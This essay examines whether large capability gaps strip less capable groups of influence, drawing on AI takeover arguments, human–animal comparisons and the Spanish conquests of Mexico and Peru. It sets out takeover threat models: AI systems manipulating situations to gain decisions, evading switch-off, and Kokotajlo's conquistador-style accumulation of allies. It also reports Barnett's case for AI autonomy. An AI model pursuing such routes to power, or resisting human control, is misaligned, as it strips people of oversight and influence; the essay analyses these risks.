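# How large capability gaps between classes of minds constrain the influence of the less capable

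## What would it mean for a less capable group to lose influence?

A capability gap is a difference between two groups of minds in how well they think, how fast they think, or how numerous and cheap to run they are. According to an old claim about the long-term future, if the gap is large enough, the less capable group loses its influence over events. Most people who discuss the claim today have humans and artificial intelligence (AI) in mind, but it applies equally to humans and chimpanzees, or to humans and brain emulations (hypothetical software copies of human brains, which their owners could duplicate and run faster than the originals). More loosely, it applies to human societies that differ greatly in technology and organisation.

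The claim has two parts, and either can hold without the other. The first is that a large gap restricts what the less capable group can bring about. The second is that when both groups share a world, the faster or more capable group ends up shaping most of what happens in it. Chimpanzees could not drain a swamp even on a planet without humans, so they would run into the limit with no other group there to outdo them. The less capable group can also stay in charge despite the gap if the more capable group is tiny, uninterested, or busy carrying out the other group's wishes. And a group can become able to do far more than its grandparents could but still see its part in events shrink because another group's abilities grew faster.

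### Gaps, influence and welfare

A class of minds is a group of thinkers with broadly similar abilities, such as humans, chimpanzees or one generation of AI systems. One class can think better than another, meaning that it makes better plans and predictions from the same information. It can also think faster, or be more numerous and cheaper, so that far more of its members can be put to work on a problem. A class can have some of these advantages without the others. A brain emulation would think no better than the person it copied, but a thousand copies running at a thousand times human speed would do a million person-years of thinking in one year.

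A group's influence is how much outcomes would change if its choices or wishes were different and everything else stayed the same. Its relative influence is its share of all influence. If humans went from having all of 100 units of influence to having 200 units out of 1,000, their influence would double but their share would fall from 100% to 20%. Nobody has a unit for influence, so these numbers only illustrate that influence and relative influence can move in opposite directions.

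Persuasion is an awkward case for the test. If a skilled persuader has shaped what people want, the world still responds to those people's wishes, so they still pass. But the persuader also has influence, indirectly, through them. The philosopher Adam Bales notes this possibility in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024). He does not count it as a loss of human influence over civilisation, though he thinks it raises similar issues.

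Welfare, relative influence and control over the general direction of events are different things, though people often confuse them. Suppose that a woman retires on savings that professional managers invest for her. Over the next twenty years her income doubles and her health care improves, while the economy around her grows tenfold. Her welfare has risen, but her relative influence has fallen, because her share of all spending is a fifth of what it was, the managers vote her shares, and her old firm no longer asks for her opinion. Neither change determines whether people like her still control where the country is heading. They might if pensioners' votes decide elections, but they might not, even with much larger savings, if money can't influence the decisions that matter.

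Bales makes similar distinctions in different terms. He uses "domination" for one party's illegitimate power over another, "incapacitation" for the loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life, and "disenfranchisement" for humanity's lack of influence over the shape of civilisation. The pensioner is becoming disenfranchised, but she has been neither dominated nor incapacitated. Bales also points out that humans will not necessarily become powerless if AI systems become powerful. If one party dominates another, the other is necessarily dominated, but one party can gain the power to get things done without the other losing it. A researcher who cures a cancer gains wealth, for example, and her patients gain years in which to act. If power is measured as a share of the total, one party's gain does mean a loss for others, but people whose share falls can still have very good lives. *By default,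 capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay about a world with artificial general intelligence (AI able to do all the economically valuable work that people do), likewise warns that imbalances of power could become permanent even in a society that could easily afford to keep everyone comfortable.

### Where the idea comes from

The distinction between welfare and control dates back at least to 1863, when Samuel Butler sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to the Press of Christchurch, New Zealand. He predicted that humans would become to machines what the horse and the dog are to humans, and would probably be better off. He expected machines to treat people kindly because they needed people to feed, repair and build them. He saw that this protection would last only until machines could reproduce without help, which he thought was very remote. The letter is partly a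 joke, and it ends with a call to destroy every machine.

Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and at some stage to take control. He said so in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, and referred his listeners to *Erewhon*. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good concluded that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he added the condition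 that it be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Turing and Good wrote about machines overtaking people, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote about what happens to people's place in the world afterwards. In *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014), he predicted much faster economic growth, a steep fall in human wages, and a future no longer shaped by human values alone. He expected no sudden jump at any point. Christiano thought the growth and the fall in wages were relatively likely and, taken together, good for human welfare. He was less sure that humans would lose control of the future, but he expected that loss to be bad and considered it the most important of the three impacts in the long run. He reasoned that most of what changes the world, from asteroids to shifting continents, pushes in no particular direction, and that human desires are the one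 strong force that pushes consistently towards chosen ends. Once machines make decisions too, there may be other such forces.

### The argument from inferiority

The most compact statement of the case comes from Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, who wrote AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* in 2024. (AI Impacts is a research project on the future of AI, and "x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects.) They begin with cars. Human control of a car may soon be a disadvantage, and therefore rare, and the same could happen wherever people now use judgement. Their argument has five steps:

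1. AI systems become much more competent than humans at making decisions.
2. Most decisions therefore go to AI systems, wherever competence matters.
3. AI systems also make decisions that nobody meant to give them, because their better decision-making lets them manipulate situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, humans lose control of the future.
5. If humans do not control the future, it will be bad according to human values.

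The first three steps are empirical. Step 1 is a forecast about technology. Step 2 is a forecast about people and institutions. It is fairly natural where they compete, since a firm that insists on the worse decision-maker will tend to lose to one that doesn't. But how far it reaches depends on the qualifier "wherever competence matters". People don't hand the choice of a parliament or a husband to the most competent chooser, and how many decisions are like that is an open question. Step 3 depends on both what AI systems can do and what they are inclined to do.

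Step 4 is the weakest part of the argument because it is partly a claim about what "making a decision" and "control" mean. A passenger who tells a self-driving car where to go makes one decision while the car makes thousands, yet the passenger still controls the trip. Counting decisions is therefore a poor way to measure influence. Step 4 holds only if people stop setting the ends, or if they keep setting them with little effect, and whether either will happen is again an empirical question. One could also object that humanity as a whole has never controlled the future, which has resulted from conflicting interests. On Christiano's picture, people's wishes can be the main thing pushing events in any direction even if people don't agree on a plan, which partly answers this objection.

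Step 5 combines a forecast about what AI systems would do with a value judgement. A group can lose its influence whether or not the step is true. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes a shorter version of the argument with a slightly different conclusion, that a future without human control will probably be bad "for humans". The pensioner's case illustrates the difference, since her country could treat her very well while becoming a place that she finds pointless or ugly.

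None of this requires the more capable party to be hostile. The shorter version of the argument omits step 3 and relies only on willing delegation. Each person who hands over a decision may be right to do so and may get a better result. The argument therefore differs from the more familiar story of an AI takeover, in which the systems seek power for themselves. Bales finds that AI power would lead to domination only if the systems were strong enough to overpower people, but not so strong that human labour was worthless to them and human resistance no threat. The argument from inferiority has no such upper limit, because a wider gap gives people more reason to delegate.

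The key counterargument, according to Grace, Young and Hart, is that people already own software that is far better than they are at what it does and that makes many "decisions" while carrying out their wishes, yet owning it does not generally seem to disempower them. This is a good objection to any argument that infers lost control directly from superior competence. How long it holds depends on whether AI systems stay like that software. A spreadsheet is superhuman at arithmetic but has no part in deciding what the budget is for. The argument that people will lose control is about systems that they would also leave to plan, hire and choose what to aim at next.

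*Ten arguments* adds a second counterargument. A company is more competent than any one person, yet people mostly avoid being overpowered by companies, because they can keep track of which ones deserve trust and because companies compete for customers. AI Impacts suggests that people could treat AI systems in the same way. Christiano had considered companies ten years earlier and was less reassured. He wrote that it would be surprising to find PepsiCo controlling 30% of the world's resources in pursuit of a mission that no human cared about. PepsiCo consists of humans, whom the law obliges to act in the interest of other humans, and this prevents such an outcome. An automated company would not consist of humans, and he would not predict with confidence that society could replace that safeguard.

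He also thought there would be too many AI systems for people to supervise closely. He asked his readers to imagine some fraction of 7 billion humans managing the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, and then 70 trillion. Each manager would have more than a thousand workers, then more than ten thousand. He argued that the AI systems people leave alone would then outnumber and outperform the ones they watch closely. This is a thought experiment, and nobody has measured such an effect. Still, it shows that the comparison with present-day software assumes a fixed ratio of AI workers to human managers, when he expected that ratio to change.

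### Decline without a takeover

Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, accepts much of the forecast but is not alarmed by it. He expects unmodified humans to become a steadily smaller part of the world, while artificial minds and humans who upgrade their own cognition hold most of the wealth, political influence and social power. He pictures this as a comfortable retirement for humanity and does not expect violence. In an April 2024 post, part of *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he argued that probably no single AI system will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. Systems whose goals differ from ours would do better to campaign for legal rights, take jobs and trade, and people could gain from the trade.

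This position differs from the argument from inferiority, although both predict that the human share of influence will fall. In Barnett's account, AI systems gain influence by earning and owning things themselves, which doesn't require humans to delegate too much. He also denies that the outcome must be bad, comparing humanity with the aristocracy in the industrial revolution, which declined as a class while many of its members prospered. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), he goes further and questions the common assumption that preventing human disempowerment should be the primary goal.

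Barnett supports the plausibility of a peaceful path with the example of genetically engineered humans. They might well surpass ordinary people in intelligence and persuasion, but few would expect them to storm the government as a result. The comparison is fair for a gap in quality but less helpful for gaps in speed and number, because engineered humans would still think at roughly human speed and take two decades to raise, whereas software can multiply as fast as somebody supplies the computers. Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to the post, agreed that a surprise seizure of the whole world was not so likely but thought it worth guarding against. A peaceful path could also be unsafe for Barnett's retired humans. They would rely on laws they no longer had the influence to write, and a majority that came to power lawfully could also lawfully cut back the rights of a small and expensive minority.

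Whether the end is comfortable or not, a gap in ability has to turn into lost influence somehow. There are seven main routes, and several could operate at once:

- Labour: others do the work better or more cheaply, and the less capable lose the bargaining power of people whom somebody needs.
- Ownership: wealth drifts towards those who manage it best.
- Delegation: people hand decisions to agents whose work they cannot check.
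- Persuasion: the more capable change what the less capable believe and want.
- Speed: events move too fast for slower minds to make real choices about them.
- Politics: rulers who no longer depend on a group's work, taxes or soldiers stop listening to it.
- Force: the more capable take what they want.

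## Does human dominance over other animals show that the smarter group prevails?

The widest capability gap anyone has observed separates humans from other animals, and those animals have very little influence over what happens to them. People who worry about AI often treat this as a precedent. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* gives their reasoning, which goes by the name of the second-species argument, in four steps:

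1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because humans have superior cognitive and coordination abilities.
2. If another "species" appears with abilities superior to those of humans, it will therefore come to dominate humans in the same way.
3. AI will in effect be a species with superior abilities.
4. AI will therefore dominate humans.

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, which sets out another version of the argument, uses "dominate" in a fairly modest sense. It means that when people and animals want the same land for different purposes, people's wishes tend to prevail. Humans can be dominant in this sense without controlling every rat. This version attributes human dominance to cognitive abilities alone and leaves out coordination.

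The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the same worry the gorilla problem. In a passage from his book quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), he writes that the gorillas' ancestors accidentally created the lineage leading to humans around ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have essentially no future beyond what humans allow. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), Russell argues that people's power over the world comes from their intelligence, so machines more intelligent than people will also be more powerful. He doesn't think this settles the matter. He wants machines that are uncertain about what humans want, and he expects them to defer to people and even let people switch them off.

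The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in 2015 why chimpanzees never flicked humanity's off switch, though they had reasons to. He answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent system would do this much better than humans.

The name "second species" comes from Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). He argues that without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that people will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, that these systems will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals that conflict with human ones, and that they will gain control of humanity's future. His argument therefore depends on conflicting goals as well as a capability gap. In his conclusion, he is most confident that much more intelligent systems will exist and least confident that they will be agents pursuing large-scale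 goals. He notes that humans succeeded through a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as through intelligence. A system with superhuman abilities but no such drive might never try to displace anyone, although people could still hand their decisions to it.

### Individual intelligence or accumulated culture?

The obvious difficulty for step 1 is that humans had the brains for most of their existence but did not dominate other animals. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) dates *Homo sapiens* to roughly 300,000 years ago and the start of agriculture to about 290,000 years after that. Perhaps a few hundred thousand people were alive 70,000 years ago, against more than eight billion today. The writer David Chapman goes further in a passage from *Better without AI*, which a reader quotes in the comments under the online post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*. He claims that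 humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that the technologies that changed this began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently without any increase in innate intelligence. If he is right, innate intelligence can't be the whole explanation, because something that stayed the same can't by itself account for such a large change.

The main rival explanation is cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that people build up over generations, beyond what any individual could invent alone. Its best-known advocates are Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who study cultural evolution. *Through Time and Across Traits* defines their "cultural niche" hypothesis as the idea that the key human adaptation is the ability to learn from others accurately enough for a population to accumulate such knowledge. *Psychedelics, Sociality, and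 Human Evolution* describes the older "cognitive niche" idea, that humans succeed in more environments than other animals mainly by thinking, and in particular by improvising solutions.

*The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, a paper on the cultural side of this debate, explains how modest individual intelligence can produce sophisticated results. Many people try variations, others copy the ones that seem to work, and the next generation starts from there. Even paper clips and dinner forks went through a series of worse designs. No stage requires a genius, yet the population can end up with tools and practices far better than a genius could have devised.

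Individual cleverness can even do harm. Henrich's example is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide, which people make edible by leaching and toasting it at length. Amounts of cyanide too small to taste can do serious harm over the years, so a cook who copies her mother's method does better than a clever one who shortens the recipe, judges the result by taste and slowly poisons her family.

Another comment under *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, summarising Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, adds that chimpanzees beat people on some tests of working memory and at some games in which the best strategy is to randomise. It also mentions isolated societies that lost the ability to make complex technology such as boats after their populations fell below a critical size. Their members had presumably not become less intelligent, but they had fewer people to learn from. Carlsmith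 (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, also considers it plausible that a single human without help or education would fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

This is good evidence that individual intelligence isn't sufficient for dominance, but not that it's unnecessary. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* cites findings that cumulative culture emerges only once individuals pass certain thresholds in problem-solving, and its own results suggest why. When members of a population know too little, copying a neighbour isn't worth the effort because the neighbour is an unreliable guide. Social life matters too. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, trace the human capacity for culture to the hunter-gatherer way of life, in which people divide tasks, cooperate with non-relatives and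 move often between camps. On their account, accurate copying, teaching and the recombination of ideas evolved as adaptations to this way of life.

Chapman's claim about chimpanzees is also too strong. Large land animals died out across the world during and after the last ice age, many of them before anyone farmed. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* reports that most current research attributes these extinctions at least partly to modern humans, though the subject remains controversial and climate change is a credible alternative. If people did contribute, foragers without writing or cities were already changing the animal life of whole continents, which chimpanzees have never done.

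So the first step of the argument needs amending. Humans dominate because populations of fairly clever individuals accumulate knowledge and act on it together. AI systems may be much better than people at accumulating knowledge, which would undercut the reassurance some people take from this version, that a clever machine on its own would be no more formidable than a clever castaway. A person needs twenty or thirty years to become an expert, and the next person has to start from nothing, whereas software that has become an expert can copy itself. Today's language models have also absorbed more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so they begin with most of what humans have written down, while early humans inherited very little from other apes. For now, this also means that the models depend on human writing. The reader who summarised Henrich's book remarks that somebody with the code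 and the computers in 1950 might not have got much out of them, because there was no internet for them to learn from.

A better reason for reassurance is that accumulating culture may be something a species either does or doesn't do. If so, humans already do it and chimpanzees don't, so AI systems can't be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. A human engineer can study a design that an AI system produced, and may understand it and build on it, whereas a chimpanzee learns nothing about metallurgy by watching a foundry. Humans and AI systems would then differ in speed and scale. This weakens the analogy considerably, but it doesn't make the gap harmless, because human societies all accumulate culture and have still differed enormously in power.

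### Cleverness among other animals

Step 2 of the argument turns one observation about humans into a general rule, but the rule mostly doesn't hold for other animals. Elephants are much more intelligent than beetles, as AI Impacts points out, but nobody thinks that elephants dominate beetles. Carlsmith makes the same point about chimpanzees, which are far more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post its author describes as underinformed musings, adds that chimpanzees live alongside leopards and lions, which fairly often kill chimpanzees they meet.

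Defenders of the argument can reply that none of these animals accumulates much knowledge, so elephants and beetles don't test the amended rule. The reply is fair, but it leaves humans as the only example of a species that accumulates knowledge on a large scale, and one example can't show how dominance varies with the size of the gap. Dominance might grow steadily as the gap widens, or it might jump at certain thresholds and barely change in between. Nobody knows whether there is another threshold above the human level, or where it would be.

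Research on brain size and survival doesn't settle much either. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared the brains of 291 living mammal species with those of 50 that died out in the Late Quaternary, the period of the ice-age extinctions. After controlling for body mass and ancestry, the researchers found that species with larger brains were more likely to survive, and that survivors' brains were on average 53% larger. They had hypothesised that larger brains made animals' behaviour more flexible, helping them cope with rapid environmental change. But Klotz cites a 2016 study by Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues that found larger-brained mammals were at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and bear smaller litters. Both findings could be right, since a large brain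 may help an animal cope with change while also slowing its species' recovery from losses. Neither finding suggests that intelligence gave any of these species influence over what humans did.

Klotz uses such evidence to question whether general intelligence is a successful strategy at all. The extinction that killed the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago eliminated about 76% of species, and the survivors tended to be small animals that ate many kinds of food and burrowed or lived in water. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years. Humans, by contrast, took only about 10,000 years to get from farming to nuclear weapons. Klotz concedes that no species before humans was intelligent enough to do anything about an asteroid.

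Klotz reasonably challenges the idea that intelligence guarantees survival, but the challenge measures how long a lineage lasts, while the second-species argument is about whose wishes count. Cyanobacteria have existed for at least 2.7 billion years and put the oxygen in the atmosphere, arguably a bigger change than anything people have made. They still have no influence in this sense, because they have no wishes.

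Even in a direct contest, the more intelligent party doesn't always win. A commenter under *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* brings up the Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 to explain why animals so often settle disputes without a serious fight. Suppose two animals want food worth 4 points, and the loser of a fight loses 10 points. Two "hawks", which always fight, each win half the time and average −3. A hawk that meets a "dove" takes all 4 points, because doves give way, and two doves get 2 each. If a fraction *p* of the population are hawks, a hawk averages 4 − 7*p* and a dove 2 − 2*p*. These are equal when *p* is 0.4, so the population settles at 40% hawks, and the doves don't die out.

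Intelligence doesn't appear in these sums. It can even be a disadvantage in the version called Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A driver who visibly commits to going straight beats a rational opponent, whose best reply is to swerve. But this helps a weaker party only if it can do harm that the stronger party cares about. One stag can wound another, but gorillas can do little to make a mining company change its plans. A wide enough capability gap may therefore matter more because conflict no longer hurts the stronger party than because that party is better at strategy.

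### What human dominance did to other species

The ice-age extinctions fell very heavily on large land mammals, birds and reptiles. According to *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, smaller land animals, plants and sea creatures of every size suffered few losses then, and nothing like it had happened before in the Cenozoic, the era that began when the large dinosaurs died out. Today people and their livestock far outweigh all wild mammals combined, but they are still a tiny part of life as a whole. Bacteria alone contain about 70 gigatonnes of carbon and plants contain much more, and Klotz calls the human share negligible.

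The remaining animals have survived for very different reasons. Cattle and chickens are numerous because people want meat, milk and eggs. Gorillas survive largely because some people value them enough to protect their forests, and because others haven't yet found a more profitable use for the land. Rats benefit from cities even though people try hard to get rid of them. Most beetles live much as they did before, because few people care about them either way.

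A species' population size is therefore a poor guide to its influence. The chicken population would collapse if people no longer wanted to eat chicken, but a change in what chickens want would have almost no effect. Gorillas are better off because the people who protect them care about them for their own sake, but what happens to them still depends on what those people want. Rats and beetles survive without human goodwill, because they are hard to eliminate or because nobody is trying, but this gives them no influence over human decisions such as where to build a city.

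The comparison between humans and animals is weakest on the question of who shapes the more capable group's purposes. Carlsmith calls the argument from chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight", mainly because chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. People will control many aspects of how they build and empower AI systems, which gives them a chance to influence what those systems want. Carlsmith adds that whether this control will be adequate is a further question.

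### Could the less capable offer something in return?

Animals might do better if they had something to trade. A common reply to the suggestion that powerful AI systems would trade with humans is that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks this reply misunderstands ants. The usual explanation is that ants have nothing people want, and that people could simply take it if they did. But ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, chasing other insects off crops, digging tunnels for cables or pipes, carrying glue into small cracks, and looking for smoke or leaks inside walls. They could also leave people's houses, which would save people the trouble of killing them. People can't take most of these services by force, because the ants themselves have to do the work.

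Grace estimates what this labour would cost. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if the ants accepted sugar. She raises this to $5 because the ants would need a reason to give up foraging. She bases their output on meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass. If they need three weeks for an animal weighing 1.5 kilograms, the colony moves about 70 grams a day. She guesses that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll, so the colony could keep the floor clean for about $5 a day, whereas a person costs around $35 an hour for light cleaning. The figures are rough, but the ants would still be worth hiring at several times the estimated cost.

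Grace argues that people can't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. Nobody can tell the ants what the job is or what they would get for it, and an ant may not have the memory to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. Simple signals would be enough. If people could tell a colony that leaving the house immediately would earn it a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain. AI systems can already talk to people, so this obstacle doesn't apply to them, even if they come to have many concepts that humans can't grasp.

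Honeyguides suggest that Grace is right about how little communication is needed. These African birds lead people to wild bees' nests. The honey hunters smoke out the bees, open the nest and take the honey, and the birds eat the wax and grubs. In some places the hunters summon the birds with a special call. Neither species could explain the arrangement to the other, but both do better than they would alone, because the birds are good at finding nests and the people are good at opening them. Ants have a similar arrangement with aphids. Grace mentions that they protect the aphids from predators, move them between feeding places and collect their honeydew.

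But honeyguides also show how little influence a successful trade can bring. The birds affect where a hunter walks that morning, but not whether somebody clears the woodland. They also can't stop people in the area from buying sugar instead, which would leave the birds without partners.

Communication also makes it easier to give orders. Horses understand people far better than ants do, and people used this to make horses work on human terms until engines could do the work more cheaply. Humans could bargain with AI systems much better than horses could with humans, since people can make contracts, hold out for a higher price and organise. How much this would help people depends on what other ways the AI systems have to get the same work done.

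Grace concedes that ants can do many things that people can't, whereas at some point there may be nothing that people can do and AI systems can't. Humans would then be less useful to AI systems than talking ants would be to humans. She doesn't expect this to happen as soon as AI systems become very powerful, and thinks that people may keep a number of niche uses for a while. She also notes that even a creature with no useful skills can offer to get out of the way. That could save its life, but it would have no say in what happened to the place it left.

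## What happened when unequal human societies met?

Human societies with very unequal power have often met, and these meetings are much better documented than the rise of humans over other apes. But they test something narrower than the argument about AI, because they can show the effects of differences in knowledge, organisation and resistance to disease, but not what happens when one side also thinks better. The Spaniards who invaded Mexico, for example, were no more intelligent by nature than the people who lived there. They had steel, horses, guns, ocean-going ships, some practice at conquering strangers, and resistance to diseases that were new to the Americas. Such cases probably understate the effect of a gap in intelligence, because the weaker society could usually learn what the stronger one knew, and the stronger one still needed other people's labour.

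### Mexico and Peru

Hernán Cortés landed on the Gulf coast of Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million people, and its island capital, Tenochtitlan, had perhaps 200,000. The Aztecs left local rulers in place and collected tribute from them, which worked as long as those rulers believed the Aztecs were unbeatable. Some neighbours had never submitted. The city-state of Tlaxcala had held out for decades, as the archaeologist David Carballo recounts in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021).

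The Tlaxcaltecs fought the Spaniards for 18 days, during which Cortés lost about a fifth of his men and half his horses. They then made peace and joined him. In November he entered Tenochtitlan, and at some point he took the emperor, Moctezuma, captive. The following spring a second Spanish force landed to arrest Cortés, who was acting without permission. He marched to the coast, defeated the new force and recruited most of its men. While he was away, his deputy massacred unarmed Aztecs at a religious festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards. They fought their way out on the night of 30 June 1520, losing hundreds of men and at least as many allies, and Tlaxcala took in the survivors.

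About 1,000 Spaniards besieged Tenochtitlan from May 1521, alongside Indigenous allies whom historians estimate at 50,000 to 200,000. The Spanish therefore made up about 0.5 to 2 percent of the attackers. Tlaxcaltec labourers had built 13 small warships under Spanish supervision, which gave the attackers control of the lake. The attackers also cut off the city's drinking water before it surrendered on 13 August.

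By then smallpox had been through the city. McCaa (1994), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, traces the outbreak to the force that came to arrest Cortés. The disease reached Tenochtitlan that autumn and killed Cuitlahuac, the ruler who had driven the Spaniards out, after eighty days on the throne. New Aztec rulers normally raided subject towns to secure their obedience. McCaa argues that Cuitlahuac's young successor had no chance to do this, while Cortés was winning the same towns over one by one. Smallpox also killed friends of the Spaniards, including the Tlaxcaltec lord who had persuaded his people to stand by them after the retreat. Even these deaths helped Cortés in one way, because by his own account the dying chiefs' people asked him to appoint their successors.

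Historians disagree about how many people died. Francis Brooks, a revisionist, called the epidemic a mild attack like those in Europe. McCaa reexamined the Spanish and Nahuatl texts and concluded that the death rate was several times Europe's, though below the one-half that some accounts give. It's also unclear why people were so vulnerable. Jones distinguishes a lack of protective genes from a lack of childhood exposure and from the hunger, exhaustion and stress that colonisation brought. If hardship was a large part of the explanation, some of the deaths resulted from Spanish power and can't also explain how the Spaniards gained that power.

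Francisco Pizarro marched into the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 men, 62 of them on horseback. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother Huáscar. On 16 November Pizarro ambushed Atahualpa in the plaza at Cajamarca, killed at least 2,000 of his counsellors, commanders and unarmed attendants, and took him prisoner. A large Inca army camped outside the town did not rescue him. Pizarro issued orders through his captive for months, executed him in July 1533, and took the capital, Cusco, that November with the help of peoples who resented Inca rule. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet, later rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake Cusco. The last Inca state held out until 1572.

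Smallpox may have helped the invaders here too. *Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples* (1993) lists the Andes among the well-documented cases of smallpox arriving before the invaders did. Many historians think it killed Huayna Capac, the brothers' father, and so led to the war over his throne. McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez question that diagnosis in *Why Blame Smallpox?* (2013).

### How much did the Spaniards do themselves?

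In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020), AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo treats these conquests as evidence about AI takeover. His third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who in 1506 helped plan Portugal's seizure of strategic ports around the Indian Ocean and had largely completed it by 1513. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons. Kokotajlo concludes that a small group can occasionally take over a large part of the world even if it starts with a tiny share of the resources, knows little about the region and is divided by infighting. Because the group needs better technology and cunning than its opponents, but not enormously better, he infers that an AI system might be dangerous long before it had godlike powers.

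Kokotajlo doesn't think technology explains everything. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He guesses, as a self-described non-expert, that the Spaniards and Portuguese were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had practised. Pizarro presumably learned from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century working their way around Africa, while Atahualpa had never met people like the Spaniards.

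A reader objected that such conquests succeeded mainly because of disease, and pointed to Africa, where people had immunity to Old World diseases and Europeans conquered little until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that such takeovers happen "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three long histories. Afonso succeeded without any help from plague, which supports Kokotajlo. But Afonso wanted ports and never tried to take over the empires behind them, so his case is weaker evidence about how much a small force can conquer.

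Kokotajlo explains the mechanism more clearly in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, which describes a military takeover as persuading people to obey. A claimant who looks like a better bet than the others beats them one at a time, and each victory brings allies for the next fight. A force of 1,000 that doubles with every victory passes 100,000 after seven. Its initial advantage only has to be large enough to keep it winning. A commenter compared this to an epidemic, in which the final number of cases can depend more on how many people there are to infect than on how infectious the disease is.

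In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall rejects the story that a few vastly outnumbered Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. According to Publishers Weekly's review, he sees the war as in many respects a civil war, because the Spaniards' Indigenous allies so heavily outnumbered them. In his later account, according to Kirkus Reviews, the main conquerors of Tenochtitlan were Indigenous leaders who had been waiting for a chance to rise against Moctezuma. Restall still gives the capability gap some role. ICT, a news outlet covering Indigenous affairs, reports that he lists Spanish steel among the causes of the Aztec defeat, along with disease and local rivalries.

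Kokotajlo and Restall both need the allies to explain the victory, but they disagree partly about who was using whom. If Tlaxcala had turned the survivors away in July 1520, the expedition would probably have ended there, so the Tlaxcaltecs had great influence over the war. In return, they won recognition as a semi-autonomous "Indian Republic" for the rest of the century. But according to Oxford University Press' article, they did not foresee how Spain would rule. In their experience, a dominant city took tribute and left its subjects' politics, religion and trade alone, whereas Spain was beginning to impose direct control. The change was gradual, because the conquerors at first left many local elites in office and took over the existing systems of tribute and forced labour.

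Kokotajlo draws a parallel with AI that fits this reading well. He imagines a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers. That side wins, and by the end the advisers have become the real rulers, with obedient humans suppressing the rest. The people in this story accept help from a stranger against a rival they already fear, as the Tlaxcaltecs did, rather than siding with AI against humanity.

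### Where Europeans had to ask permission

The Americas were also an exception. J. C. Sharman, a scholar of international relations, argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans had no general military superiority over Asian and African states before the industrial age. He disputes the theory that constant war in Europe produced better weapons, larger armies and stronger states, which then conquered the world. The large state armies stayed in Europe, while small, often semi-private expeditions went overseas. Portugal and the Habsburgs did commit huge numbers of men and a great deal of money to North Africa, but they gained little, according to a review of the book in Asian Review of Books. In 1698 the Omanis took Mombasa from the Portuguese despite its European-style fortifications.

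Europeans in Asia usually got what they wanted by deferring to local rulers. They held coastal ports, often only because the local ruler allowed it, and their trading rights depended largely on the goodwill of powers such as the Mughal and Chinese empires, according to Times Higher Education's review of *Empires of the Weak*. HistoryNet describes Japanese battles of 1575 and 1600 as being as sophisticated as any in the West, and China as far too strong to challenge on its own ground. Sharman's article *Myths of military revolution* attributes early European expansion to local allies and, above all, to deference towards powerful non-Western states.

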